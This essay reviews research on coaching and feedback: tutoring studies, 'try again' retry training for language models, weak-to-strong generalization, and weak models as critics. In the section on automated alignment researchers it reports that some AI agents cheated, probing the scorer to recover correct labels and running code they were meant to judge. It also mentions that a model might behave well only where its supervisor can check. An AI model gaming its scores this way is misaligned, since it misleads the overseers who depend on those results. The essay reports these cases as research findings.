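The tutors knew their subject, which is less encouraging, because a tutor who knows the answer can steer a pupil towards it with questions alone. About 73% of their prompts contained some biology, for example by asking what a septum is, and the rest were content-free.

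Two other experiments that Chi and colleagues describe are closer to coaching by someone without special knowledge. In 1994 Chi and a different group of colleagues had an experimenter prompt 14 pupils after each sentence of a similar passage, mostly with content-free questions, while ten other pupils read it twice without prompts. The prompted pupils did better by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 64th, and the advantage was larger on the harder questions. In 1998 Coleman had pupils work on photosynthesis problems in groups of three. They took turns choosing a prompt from a set of cards, such as one to explain why an answer was right or wrong. These pupils remembered and understood more than those in control groups, although the classmate choosing the prompt presumably knew no more than the other two.

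So a person who knows no more than the pupils can prompt them usefully, at least when they have been reading or listening without thinking hard. An expert who habitually questions their own decisions has less to gain. Some prompts, such as "Did you understand that?", may not help anyone. In the first tutoring study, pupils' replies to such questions were unrelated to how much they learned, although pupils who spontaneously commented on their own understanding learned more.

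### The ski instructors

The tennis coach Timothy Gallwey, author of *The Inner Game of Tennis*, is a more extreme example. According to Grinnell College's *Tim Gallwey the Inner Game* (2023), he believed that the real obstacles to playing well lie in the player, not in the opponent's skill. He therefore asked questions that made players notice what they were doing, instead of correcting their strokes. *Inside Out* (Coaching at Work, 2010) reports that he trained John Whitmore, a retired racing driver, and that the two worked together on a tennis school in Britain and a ski school in the Alps.

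In Whitmore's story, the tennis school once ran short of coaches and borrowed some ski instructors who knew Gallwey's method but not tennis. They carried rackets and promised not to use them. Whitmore said they coached about as well as the tennis coaches and occasionally better, because they couldn't recognize technical faults and so didn't focus on them.

This is an anecdote from a man who made his living from this kind of coaching. As he told it, nobody measured the pupils' play or randomly assigned them to coaches. The pupils may have improved simply because they spent an hour hitting balls. Chi and colleagues did measure the results of a similar method, but their tutors knew biology, so their study doesn't test the most surprising part of the story, that a coach can help without knowing the subject. A direct test would randomly assign both beginners and strong players to a tennis coach,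 a ski instructor or an hour's practice alone. Someone who didn't know the groups would then score their play.

### Training models to try again

The simplest prompt of this kind for a language model is "try again", but some models respond to it badly. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. The model normally gets one attempt per question. When a model trained this way failed a question five times in a row, all five answers were identical in about 70% of cases.

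Their remedy is to give the model up to five attempts at each exercise during training. After each wrong answer, the program adds a message such as "try again", with no hint about the mistake. The exercise ends once the model answers correctly. A right answer earns less reward the later it comes, and the model loses some reward for repeating itself. It therefore learns to get the answer as early as it can and to try something different when it fails.

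Liu, Wang and colleagues compared this with ordinary one-attempt training. The ordinary model made five independent attempts at each question, while the other made up to five in sequence and saw "try again" after each failure. Either model succeeded if any of its attempts was right. Retry training raised the success rate by up to 14%. These are some of the results for a model with three billion parameters that practiced on mathematics:

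| Test | Before training | One-attempt training | "Try again" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics like the training questions | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 68.0% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| Questions about theorems (TheoremQA) | 28.3% | 32.0% | 40.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 75.2% | 66.8% | 85.2% |

The result in the last row is weak evidence of reasoning. MMLU questions have four options, so anyone told "try again" after each wrong choice can find the right one within four attempts by working through the list. The model may simply have learned not to pick the same option twice.

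Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried a similar method on an even smaller model. They compared a version trained with retries to one trained the ordinary way, and gave both the same feedback in the test. On five sets of mathematics problems, a second attempt raised the retry-trained version's accuracy from 45.6% to 52.5%, correcting about 13% of its wrong answers. The other version's accuracy rose only from 42.3% to 43.2%, which corrected less than 2% of its wrong answers.

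Retry training also seemed to improve the first attempt slightly, but the evidence is weak. The advantage comes from two small sets of competition problems, on which the retry-trained model solved about six more problems in total. It did worse on two larger sets and equally well on the fifth.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. They object that the earlier "try again" comparison was unfair because only one of the models was told that its previous answers were wrong. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with either one attempt or up to eight, then tested both versions with and without feedback. With feedback and eight turns, both did about equally well. Without feedback, the model trained with retries did worse. The gap was smaller when the reward shrank with each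 extra attempt, presumably because this encouraged correct first answers.

The objection to the comparison is fair, but the results conflict less than the titles suggest. GSM8K leaves little room for improvement, and in the experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues, too, retry training added only 2.3 points there. Their reward also shrank with each attempt, which may be why they saw no loss on first answers. Chung and colleagues used harder problems, gave both models the same feedback and still found a clear benefit from retry training. It probably helps when a model gets many questions wrong and needs to learn how to use a second attempt.

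There is also a problem with how Liu, Song and colleagues measured performance without feedback. They gave each model eight independent attempts but set its temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero, so the eight attempts should be practically identical. Their result is therefore evidence about a single attempt and doesn't show how well the models do when they can produce eight different answers.

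### The information in "try again"

In all three experiments, a program compared the model's answer with an answer key, and the model saw the retry message only if the answer was wrong. The program was therefore a verifier, and "try again" meant "that answer is wrong". This is at most one bit of information, but the model had no sure way of getting it alone. The prompt would be content-free only if it also followed right answers.

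Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a second attempt fixes 20% of its wrong answers. If a verifier identifies the 40 wrong answers and the model retries only those, it fixes 8 and ends with 68. Without a verifier, the coach has to ask for a retry on all 100. The model still fixes 8, but if it also changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones, it loses 6 and ends with 62. Knowing which answers to retry therefore accounts for 6 of the 8 points gained with the verifier.

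In general, if the model's accuracy is a, a retry fixes a share f of wrong answers and spoils a share s of right ones, then

accuracy after retrying everything = a + f(1 − a) − s·a

Blind retries work out worse for a stronger performer. At 90% accuracy with the same f and s, retrying only the wrong answers gives 92%, but retrying everything gives 83%, because there are nine times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to fix. Blind retries would help this performer only if they spoiled fewer than about 2% of its right answers. Strong performers may well be harder to talk out of a right answer, but the difference would have to be large for blind retries to help.

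A coach could replace the answer key without being able to solve the problems. Suppose it questions 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The model that started at 60% then rises to 64.4%, while the one that started at 90% falls to 89.6%. A weaker coach therefore needs to judge more accurately which answers to question when the performer is better.

People often unintentionally reveal the same information, namely whether an answer is right. If a teacher asks "Are you sure?" only after mistakes, the pupil soon learns that the question means the answer is wrong. Dvoretsky gave Dolmatov this information openly when he rejected his solutions.

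Training a model to revise is harder without telling it whether its first answer was right. Chung and colleagues point to an earlier method, SCoRe, which asks for a second attempt without giving this information. SCoRe needs a careful two-stage training process because the model otherwise has a strong incentive to repeat its first answer, since a performer who can't tell which answers are wrong often does best to leave them alone.

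### Naming the fix, the problem or neither

A coach who knows that an answer is wrong may be able to say more than that. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured what each extra piece of information adds. They took good answers to difficult questions, mostly in programming and mathematics, and had a model plant one error in each. The model might swap cause and effect, replace a name, reverse a condition or leave out something essential. For example, it could turn a command that deletes inactive user accounts into one that deletes every account.

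They then prompted a large model and a small one to improve the answers, giving them either no feedback or one of three kinds. The most detailed kind explained how to fix the error, the next only described the problem, and the briefest only indicated that the answer was wrong. Another model judged whether each revision had removed the error.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed with no feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
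| Gain from saying only that a problem exists | +3.4 points | +10.3 points |
| Gain from naming the problem | +6.3 points | +16.7 points |
| Gain from naming the fix | +9.3 points | +31.6 points |

The large model fixed most of the errors when asked only for an improvement. Telling either model that something was wrong produced about a third of the gain from explaining the fix.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues emphasize that the small model benefited more, but it also had far more errors left to fix. The bare warning reduced the errors that each model missed on its own by about 25% for the large model and 20% for the small one. Naming the problem reduced them by 46% and 33%, and naming the fix by 68% and 62%. By this measure, the stronger model made better use of every kind of feedback. Its advantage was largest when the feedback named the problem but not the fix, which is the kind of help a weaker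 coach is most likely to be able to give.

However, the experiment makes the coach's job look easier than it is. Every answer contained a planted error, so the warning was always true and could not spoil a fully correct answer. The feedback also came from the model that had planted the error, whereas a real coach has to find the mistake first.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore also used complaints from real conversations between people and chatbots. The large model dealt with the complaint in 89% of cases with the user's feedback and 70% without it. For the small model, the figures were 53% with feedback and 26% without. These results are less reliable because the judging model agreed only weakly with human checkers on these conversations. Users also know what they wanted, which is an advantage unrelated to skill.

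Improvements of this kind are easy to overlook. A strong model compared pairs of the large model's revisions of the planted errors, one made with feedback and one without. It preferred the revision without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one with feedback in only 27.2%, although feedback had led to more fixes. Even when only the revision with feedback had removed the error, the strong model chose it just 54.6% of the time. It seemed to favor changes in style over corrections of substance. The people who played Word Scramble also misjudged which advice had helped them, so experiments on coaching should check the answers directly where possible.

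### When one bit is not enough

A bare "wrong" is less useful when an answer can be wrong in several ways at once. *CriticGEC* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Chinese grammar correction. A sentence may need several changes, and a model can miss some, make others badly and alter text that was already correct. Recall is the share of the necessary changes that the model makes, and precision is the share of its changes that are right.

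When the critic could tell the model only that its answer was correct or that it should try again, recall rose from 11.5% to 14.1% and precision fell from 22.7% to 20.1%. Precision fell by about as much as recall rose, though Chang and colleagues call the fall sharp. The combined score, which gives more weight to precision, fell from 19.0 to 18.5. Being told to try again didn't indicate whether the model had changed too much or too little, and the model apparently responded by changing more. With full written comments from the same critic, the combined score rose to 46.4.

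The yes-or-no verdict in this experiment came from a trained critic that sees no answer key, so some of its warnings must have been false. As in the worked example, a false warning can lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The experiment can't separate this damage from the effect of the verdict's lack of detail.

### "Let's think step by step"

In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that models solved more reasoning problems after seeing worked examples with the steps written out. Kojima and colleagues found that same year that adding "Let's think step by step", the best-known generic prompt for language models, could have a similar effect. This was a clear case of elicitation, because the phrase contains nothing about the problem and the person who types it doesn't need to be able to solve it.

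Developers have since made this behavior part of training. Reasoning models now work through a problem at length before they answer, and reinforcement learning rewards the reasoning that leads to right answers. Asking such a model to think step by step is mostly asking for what it already does, so the phrase probably adds much less than it did in 2022.

Other generic prompts may lose their value in the same way. Once a model has been trained to check its work and abandon failed approaches, reminding it to do so is redundant, just as an experienced surgeon gains little from being told to concentrate. But a warning that a particular answer is wrong remains useful until the model can detect the error itself.

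## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's answers

A coach can also teach by doing the task and having the performer learn from the result. A weaker coach will get some examples wrong, and a performer who copied them all would end up no better than the coach. But in experiments on weak-to-strong training, the stronger model usually ends up better than the weaker model that taught it.

### The original experiments

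In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people could train AI systems that outperform them. They used small models in place of the people. First they trained a small model on correct answers to a task. This weak teacher then answered new questions, making some mistakes, and they trained a larger model on its answers. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million.

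The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copied its teacher exactly would have a PGR of zero.

| Task | What the model does | Gap recovered by plain training |
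|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Chooses between two answers, for instance about ethics or common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Finds the best first move | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Reward modeling | Predicts which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

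Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks, but in chess they recovered less of it from a given teacher. The poor result on reward modeling is a concern because developers train chatbots to produce replies that a reward model rates highly.

Plain training penalizes the student whenever it disagrees with the teacher. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term slightly worsened results for smaller students, presumably because their answers were less reliable.

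In chess, large students recovered more of the gap when the researchers used a chain of models, each teaching a somewhat larger one. The chain helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. For reward modeling, first training the student to write the kind of replies it would later judge raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points.

### How much the teacher adds

PGR can overstate what the teacher contributed because it compares the student with its teacher, not with the same student before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on a 1-billion-parameter teacher's answers to general-knowledge questions.

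| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 43.1% |
| Student before training | 73.8% |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers | 74.7% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 81.2% |

The PGR is 31.6/38.1, or 83%, but the student already had most of its 31.6-point lead over the teacher before training on the teacher's answers. That training added 0.9 points, 12% of the 7.4 points that training on correct answers added. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report the 12%, which better measures the teacher's contribution.

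The same problem may affect the original language results. On many tasks, the largest models in those experiments did about as well after seeing five correctly labeled examples in a prompt as after full training, so they needed very little help to use abilities they already had. For the largest students, five examples with the weak teacher's labels also worked about as well as plain training on its labels.

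In a more extreme case, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a teacher model that solved only 6.9% of chess puzzles. Under the same test conditions, a student with 14 billion parameters solved none before training and 38.1% after training on a random selection of the teacher's moves. That was nearly as many as a student trained on correct moves solved (39.9%). Most of the teacher's moves must have been wrong, so they can't have taught the student much chess. The student probably learned what kind of answer the test required and chose its moves using chess knowledge it already had.

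### Why the student can do better

A model pretrained on millions of film reviews can already distinguish praise from criticism. The teacher's labels only have to indicate that the task is to make this distinction, and labels that are right most of the time may be enough.

How much a student improves on its teacher also depends on whether the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern. If a teacher mislabels reviews at random, the student can't learn a simple rule that reproduces the mistakes. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) that students improve on their teachers when they can't fit the teachers' mistakes without making additional errors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though larger models can memorize them more easily.

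Researchers can also stop training before the student has copied the teacher's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on reward modeling often rose and then began to fall well before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 points on reward modeling and 15 points on the language tasks, but researchers need correct answers to identify that moment.

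*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes this process in a simple network. Suppose a weak model can recognize a dog by its face but not by its tail. It will correctly label a picture that shows both. A stronger student can learn from that picture that the tail is also a sign of a dog, and can then recognize dogs from their tails alone, where the teacher could only guess. Oh and colleagues proved that, given plenty of data, such a student can make almost no errors while still disagreeing with some of the teacher's labels. When they kept training the student until it matched all the labels, its error rate rose to about the teacher's.

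### A guaranteed gain

In some cases, the student's disagreement with its teacher guarantees an improvement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Error here is the average squared distance from the correct answers. Misfit is the average squared distance between the teacher's answers and the student's, after the student has learned to match the teacher as closely as it can. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

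For example, suppose the correct answers to three questions are 1, 2 and 3, and the student can only learn answers that lie on a straight line. One teacher is erratic and the other always answers one too high.

| | Answers | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic teacher | 2, 0, 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Consistent teacher | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The straight line closest to the erratic teacher's answers is the correct one, so the student gets everything right. The consistent teacher is more accurate, but its answers already lie on a line, so its student copies them perfectly, including the mistake, and does worse than the erratic teacher's student.

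The proof assumes that the student could represent the correct answers exactly, which rules out a student that disagrees with its teacher only because the task is too hard for it. The proof also assumes that any blend of two rules the student can learn is itself a rule it can learn. This holds if training adjusts only the model's last layer, but not in general if it adjusts the whole model.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to students with several teachers and drops the assumption that the student could be exactly right. In one example, the weak teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error is higher when the teachers' largest errors are of a kind that the student can represent and therefore learn.

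Unlabeled data, no matter how much there is, isn't always enough to determine which teacher a student should trust more, because two situations can look identical without correct answers yet require opposite choices. A limited number of correct answers can be enough to determine which teacher to trust.

### When the student copies the mistakes

If a teacher labels every sarcastic review as praise, a student can easily learn to make the same mistake. In the original experiments, students given plain training often agreed with their teachers more than the teachers were right, so they must have repeated some of the teachers' errors.

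Unfamiliar material can cause worse failures. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), weak teachers labeled images unlike those they had learned from, and the student ended up less accurate than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines teachers and data with systematic biases, such as those caused by including few people from some groups. It proposes training the student again on the examples the student is most confident about, although that can't help much if the student is confidently wrong.

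Human pupils who copy demonstrations face the same risk. If a tennis coach's ball toss wanders a little to either side, a pupil who sees many serves can ignore the variation. But if the coach drops his elbow every time, the pupil may think it is part of the technique. A strong player might already know this is a mistake, just as a large model can ignore some of its teacher's labels. Pat Summitt rarely demonstrated anything to her players, and a coach who only comments provides no faulty example to copy. The same is true of AI critics that mark errors and leave the revision to the performer.

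Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about human teachers. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, so they may copy their teachers' errors more than the students in these experiments did, which had little practice at imitating small models. The students were also pretrained on plenty of human-level work, and abilities beyond the human level may be harder to bring out. A very capable model might also do what its supervisor wants only where the supervisor can check.

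### Choosing which answers to trust

A weak teacher does less harm if the student learns only from the answers that are probably right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate, from the teacher's internal activity, how likely each answer was to be correct, and kept the answers with the highest estimates. The student that had scored only 74.7% on general knowledge now scored 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it scored when trained on correct answers. The network needs correct answers to train on, but these can come from other questions in the same format.

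In chess, the 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on trusted moves, compared with 39.9% after training on correct moves for randomly chosen puzzles. Most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles, since the student solved 43.6% after training on correct moves for the trusted puzzles. The trusted puzzles were easier on average, but training on unfiltered moves for equally easy puzzles resulted in a score of only 35.9%. It seems that even a very weak teacher can help when its answers are limited to those it is likely to get right, much as a modest tennis player might demonstrate only the shots he hits reliably.

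A weak teacher may also do better if it only has to judge. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a model with 125 million parameters on human preferences between chatbot replies, then had it choose between further pairs. Larger models trained on its choices wrote replies that a separate reward model scored slightly higher than those of models trained on people's choices (6.91 against 6.69 for the largest). Using a bigger judge made little difference. GPT-4 did slightly worse than the small model, but it worked from a prompt alone, without training on human preferences.

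This looks much better than the original reward-modeling experiments, in which Burns and colleagues recovered 10% of the gap. But those experiments tested how well students predicted people's preferences, while Tao and Li tested the replies that models wrote after training. Tao and Li also compared the small model with human raters, who make mistakes too. When the small model disagreed with the raters, its choice was better nearly half the time.

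*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also suggests that weak labels may not be the main problem in reward modeling. When tested on a different set of preferences from the training set, reward models given plain weak-to-strong training were only 1.15 points less accurate than models trained on correct labels. The best method reduced this gap to 0.23 points, and much of its remaining shortfall came from the change of dataset, which also affected models trained on correct labels.

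### Automated researchers

Because PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, AI systems can search for better training methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt by nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6. They had to find a way to train a Qwen model with four billion parameters using a teacher with half a billion. The Qwen model's main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The agents proposed methods, wrote the code, ran the training and shared their findings on a forum. After each attempt, they received its PGR from a server.

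Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without different starting points, the agents settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though their PGR was still almost three times the human result. A fixed workflow also reduced their progress.

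The comparison doesn't show that the agents were better researchers per hour of work, because they had far more working time than two people have in a week and could invent new methods while the people only tuned old ones. They also had unlimited scored attempts, which made it easier to find a method that suited this particular test. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that some agents cheated. They worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose, and in a coding task they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected.

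Tests on other tasks are therefore better evidence. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics. Its PGR in coding was 0.47, about twice the human result. Another leading method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding, where it relied on judgments that the student couldn't make well.

In a trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy improved by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary describes the method used in this trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that it recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original task. So we can't tell from this trial whether the method that recovered 0.97 of the gap would work on a large model. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out the large model's own judgments well enough.

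Several of the successful methods rely heavily on what the student already knows. One, with a PGR of 0.93, looks in the student's internal activity for a pattern that separates true answers from false ones. This step uses no labels, so it can't determine which side of the pattern is "true". The method decides that by a majority of the weak teacher's labels, so the teacher only needs to be right more often than wrong. It then gives more weight to training examples on which the teacher and the pattern agree.

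### Weaker models as a contrast

A stronger model can also improve by learning how a poor answer differs from a worse one, even if neither is worth copying. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports experiments in which a model with eight billion parameters and two weaker models, with three billion and about one billion, answered grade-school mathematics problems. Training the strongest model to imitate the weaker models' answers made it worse, but training it to prefer the three-billion model's answers to the one-billion model's made it better. Similarly, a tennis coach with a weak serve could demonstrate a bad serve and a slightly better one.

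This method requires knowing which of the two weak models is better, but not knowing the right answers. Developers have used it in practice. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that imitating a 32-billion-parameter model's answers lowered a partly trained model's scores on every test. Training the same model to prefer those answers over a 0.6-billion-parameter model's answers led to strong gains in mathematics and code. But results on small models have been disappointing. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), similar pairs of answers raised a one-billion-parameter model's average score by only 0.5 to 0.7 points.

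In *Weak-Driven Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use an earlier version of a model to improve the current one. A language model gives every possible next token, or piece of text, a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers a wrong token's score in proportion to its probability, so once that probability is down to 1%, training hardly lowers the score further. Chen and colleagues therefore blend the model's scores with those of the earlier version, which still gives the wrong token a higher probability, and keep the correct token as the target.

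Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The current model gives the wrong one a probability of 1%, and the earlier version gives it 30%. Averaging their scores gives it a probability of about 6%. Half of the resulting push against the mistake goes to the current model, which is still about three times as strong a push as without averaging.

This method raised the average mathematics scores of three models with three to eight billion parameters by 2.9 to 5.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The largest model scored 72.8% with it, compared with 66.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 70.8% with the best rival method. Each comparison is based on a single run, so the smaller differences may be partly chance. Blending the scores of the earlier and current versions also changes little unless the two versions differ enough. Unlike weak-to-strong training, the method uses correct answers throughout,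 so it can't help where nobody knows the correct answers.

*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a student model with a weak teacher and a strong one. The student writes an answer, and both teachers assign probabilities to the tokens it could have used at each step. Training changes the student's probability for a token only if it lies between the two teachers' probabilities, and moves it towards the strong teacher's.

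To test whether the comparison identifies important tokens, Hou and colleagues took 50 problems that the weak teacher had failed eight times each. At points where the student's probability lay between the teachers', they let one teacher write the next four tokens. The student generally became more accurate when the strong teacher wrote them and less accurate when the weak one did.

After training, two students made 16 attempts at each of 173 competition problems. One solved 65.3% of the problems at least once, matching its strong teacher, a model with more than twice as many parameters. The best rival method reached 57.8%. The other student solved 77.5%, compared with 75.1% for the best rival, a difference of only four problems.

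## A weaker model as critic and as editor

In weak-to-strong training, the stronger model trains on the weaker model's complete answers and may copy the wrong ones. A weaker model could instead comment on the stronger model's answers. OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early example from 2024, pointed out bugs to people reviewing code. In newer experiments, the comments go directly to the stronger model.

These experiments use the weaker model as either a critic or an editor. A critic comments on the performer's answer and leaves the revision to the performer. An editor reads the performer's answer and writes the final one itself, so its own mistakes can end up in the result.

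### Comments from a weaker model

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the critic design in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model answers again after seeing the comments. Jin and colleagues argue that the critic doesn't need to solve the problem. It may be enough to say that a condition is missing or that the strong model should check an unusual case, as long as the comment isn't misleading.

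The experiments used three tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. On both, the performer was Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and the critic was a smaller version with 3.8 billion. The third test was 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On that test, the performer had eight billion parameters and solved 71.7% of the problems alone, while the critic had 1.7 billion and solved 40%.

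The results use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@16 is what the model would score if someone could always pick out a right answer from 16 attempts. With a critic, each attempt is a full cycle of answer, comment and revision.

| | GPQA, pass@1 | GPQA, pass@16 | IFEval, pass@1 | IFEval, pass@16 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@16 |
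|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 50.5% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 77.8% | 71.7% | 86.7% |
| With the weak critic | 52.0% | 90.4% | 72.1% | 90.8% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Best critique, reused | 51.5% | 92.4% | 73.8% | 90.9% | – | – |
| Random critique, reused | 52.0% | 87.4% | 71.3% | 88.5% | – | – |
| Worst critique, reused | 51.5% | 83.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% | – | – |

With the critic, the model answers about three more GPQA questions and two more AIME problems correctly at pass@1. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and only the gain on IFEval is large.

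On GPQA, the critiques may have mostly made the answers more varied. Accuracy on single attempts hardly changed, and because the questions are multiple-choice, more varied answers could explain the seemingly more impressive gain at pass@16.

Jin and colleagues conclude that critiques help more than extra attempts. But each critique cycle uses two answers from the strong model, so the fair comparison is with twice as many independent attempts. On GPQA, four cycles reached 77.3% and eight independent attempts reached 81.3%, although eight cycles (86.4%) beat 16 attempts (83.8%). On the AIME, eight cycles reached 85.0%, slightly less than the 86.7% from 16 attempts. Critiques are clearly better only on IFEval, where two cycles (79.7%) beat even 16 independent attempts.

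The last three rows of the table show whether critique quality matters. For each question, the researchers chose one critique and gave it to the performer with each of the performer's first answers. The best critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the worst was one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. On GPQA at pass@16, the best critique beat the worst by nine points, and the worst was no better than no critique.

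Misleading comments therefore seem able to cancel the benefit of a critic. But part of the gap arises because the researchers chose the critiques by their results on the same questions. The differences at pass@1 are also hard to interpret, since a single cycle produces only one critique to choose from.

### Revising without any advice

Even the worst critiques raised IFEval accuracy from 61.6% to 68.3%, almost two thirds of the gain with ordinary critiques. At pass@16, they achieved nearly four fifths of the gain with ordinary critiques. Much of the improvement may therefore come from revising the answer, regardless of the critique's content. The experiment can't settle this because the performer never revised its answer after a content-free prompt. The "worst" critiques are a poor substitute because on many questions no critique had done any harm, and the one used there was presumably an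 ordinary critique.

A prompt such as "Check that you have followed every instruction" might work well on a test like IFEval, because a model doesn't need expert advice to notice that it has exceeded a word limit.

In *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-4o read 150 computer-science papers and propose a follow-up to each. A program converted the texts into lists of numbers and scored their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. The model's proposals stayed too close to the original papers. Their average similarity to the originals was about 0.77, while papers that later cited the originals had a typical similarity of 0.62.

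The model then revised each proposal twice, with one of four kinds of feedback. The table shows how much further the proposals moved from the original paper. It also includes a newer model, gpt-5.4-mini, which worked on different papers.

| Feedback before each revision | gpt-4o | gpt-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on distance, such as to take a bigger step | 0.087 | 0.061 |
| Written comments from a reviewer | 0.063 | 0.050 |
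| Only a request for an improved version | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| A score for similarity to real later papers | 0.032 | 0.008 |

For gpt-4o, the bare request had over two thirds of the effect of the written comments and about half the effect of the advice on distance. For gpt-5.4-mini, the shares were about two fifths and a third, respectively. Without the bare request as a comparison, the critic would have received credit for all of the change.

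On 150 new papers, written comments moved gpt-4o's proposals 0.023 further from their sources than the bare request did, and advice on distance moved them 0.040 further. But the reviewer was another copy of gpt-4o, not a weaker model, and a proposal further from its source isn't necessarily a better idea.

A critic that only grades may achieve little, as the similarity score in the last row shows. The critic told the performer how close its proposal was to the nearest real later paper, and the performer had to try to get closer. Although this critic in effect had access to future research, the proposals ended up slightly less similar to the later papers than before. Showing the model all its earlier scores hardly helped. When Aguilar Martín instead revealed the title of one real later paper, gpt-4o's ideas moved much closer to that paper. At least over two revisions, specific information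 was much more useful than an accurate grade.

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on creative and practical writing, which has no answer key. Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, wrote responses to 1,000 prompts and revised them, and another model scored the results out of 100.

| What the performer saw before revising | Improvement |
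|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 |
| The same general critique for every response | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's comments on a different response | 0.55 |
| Comments from an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
| The trained critic's comments on this response | 2.78 |

Asking for a revision with no critique produced about two thirds of the apparent benefit of the untrained critic, but only about a third of that of the trained critic. Comments written for a different response did worse than no comments. The trained critic's advantage therefore came from what it said about the particular response, rather than from simply having detailed feedback.

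The choice of comparison can reverse a result. In the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the judging model tended to prefer revisions made without user feedback to those made with it. But it preferred the revisions made with feedback to a one-stage baseline, by 51.0% to 37.6%.

Critics can also get credit for improvements that came from a verifier. In *A-PROS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 attempted 367 programming contest problems, and an online judge tested each program. GPT-5 solved 39 at first and between 85 and 90 after up to three rounds with one of three critics. But the judge's verdicts also showed which programs had failed, as in the experiments with retry prompts after wrong answers. The three critics were quite different but led to similar totals, which suggests that the choice of critic mattered less than the verdicts and the extra attempts.

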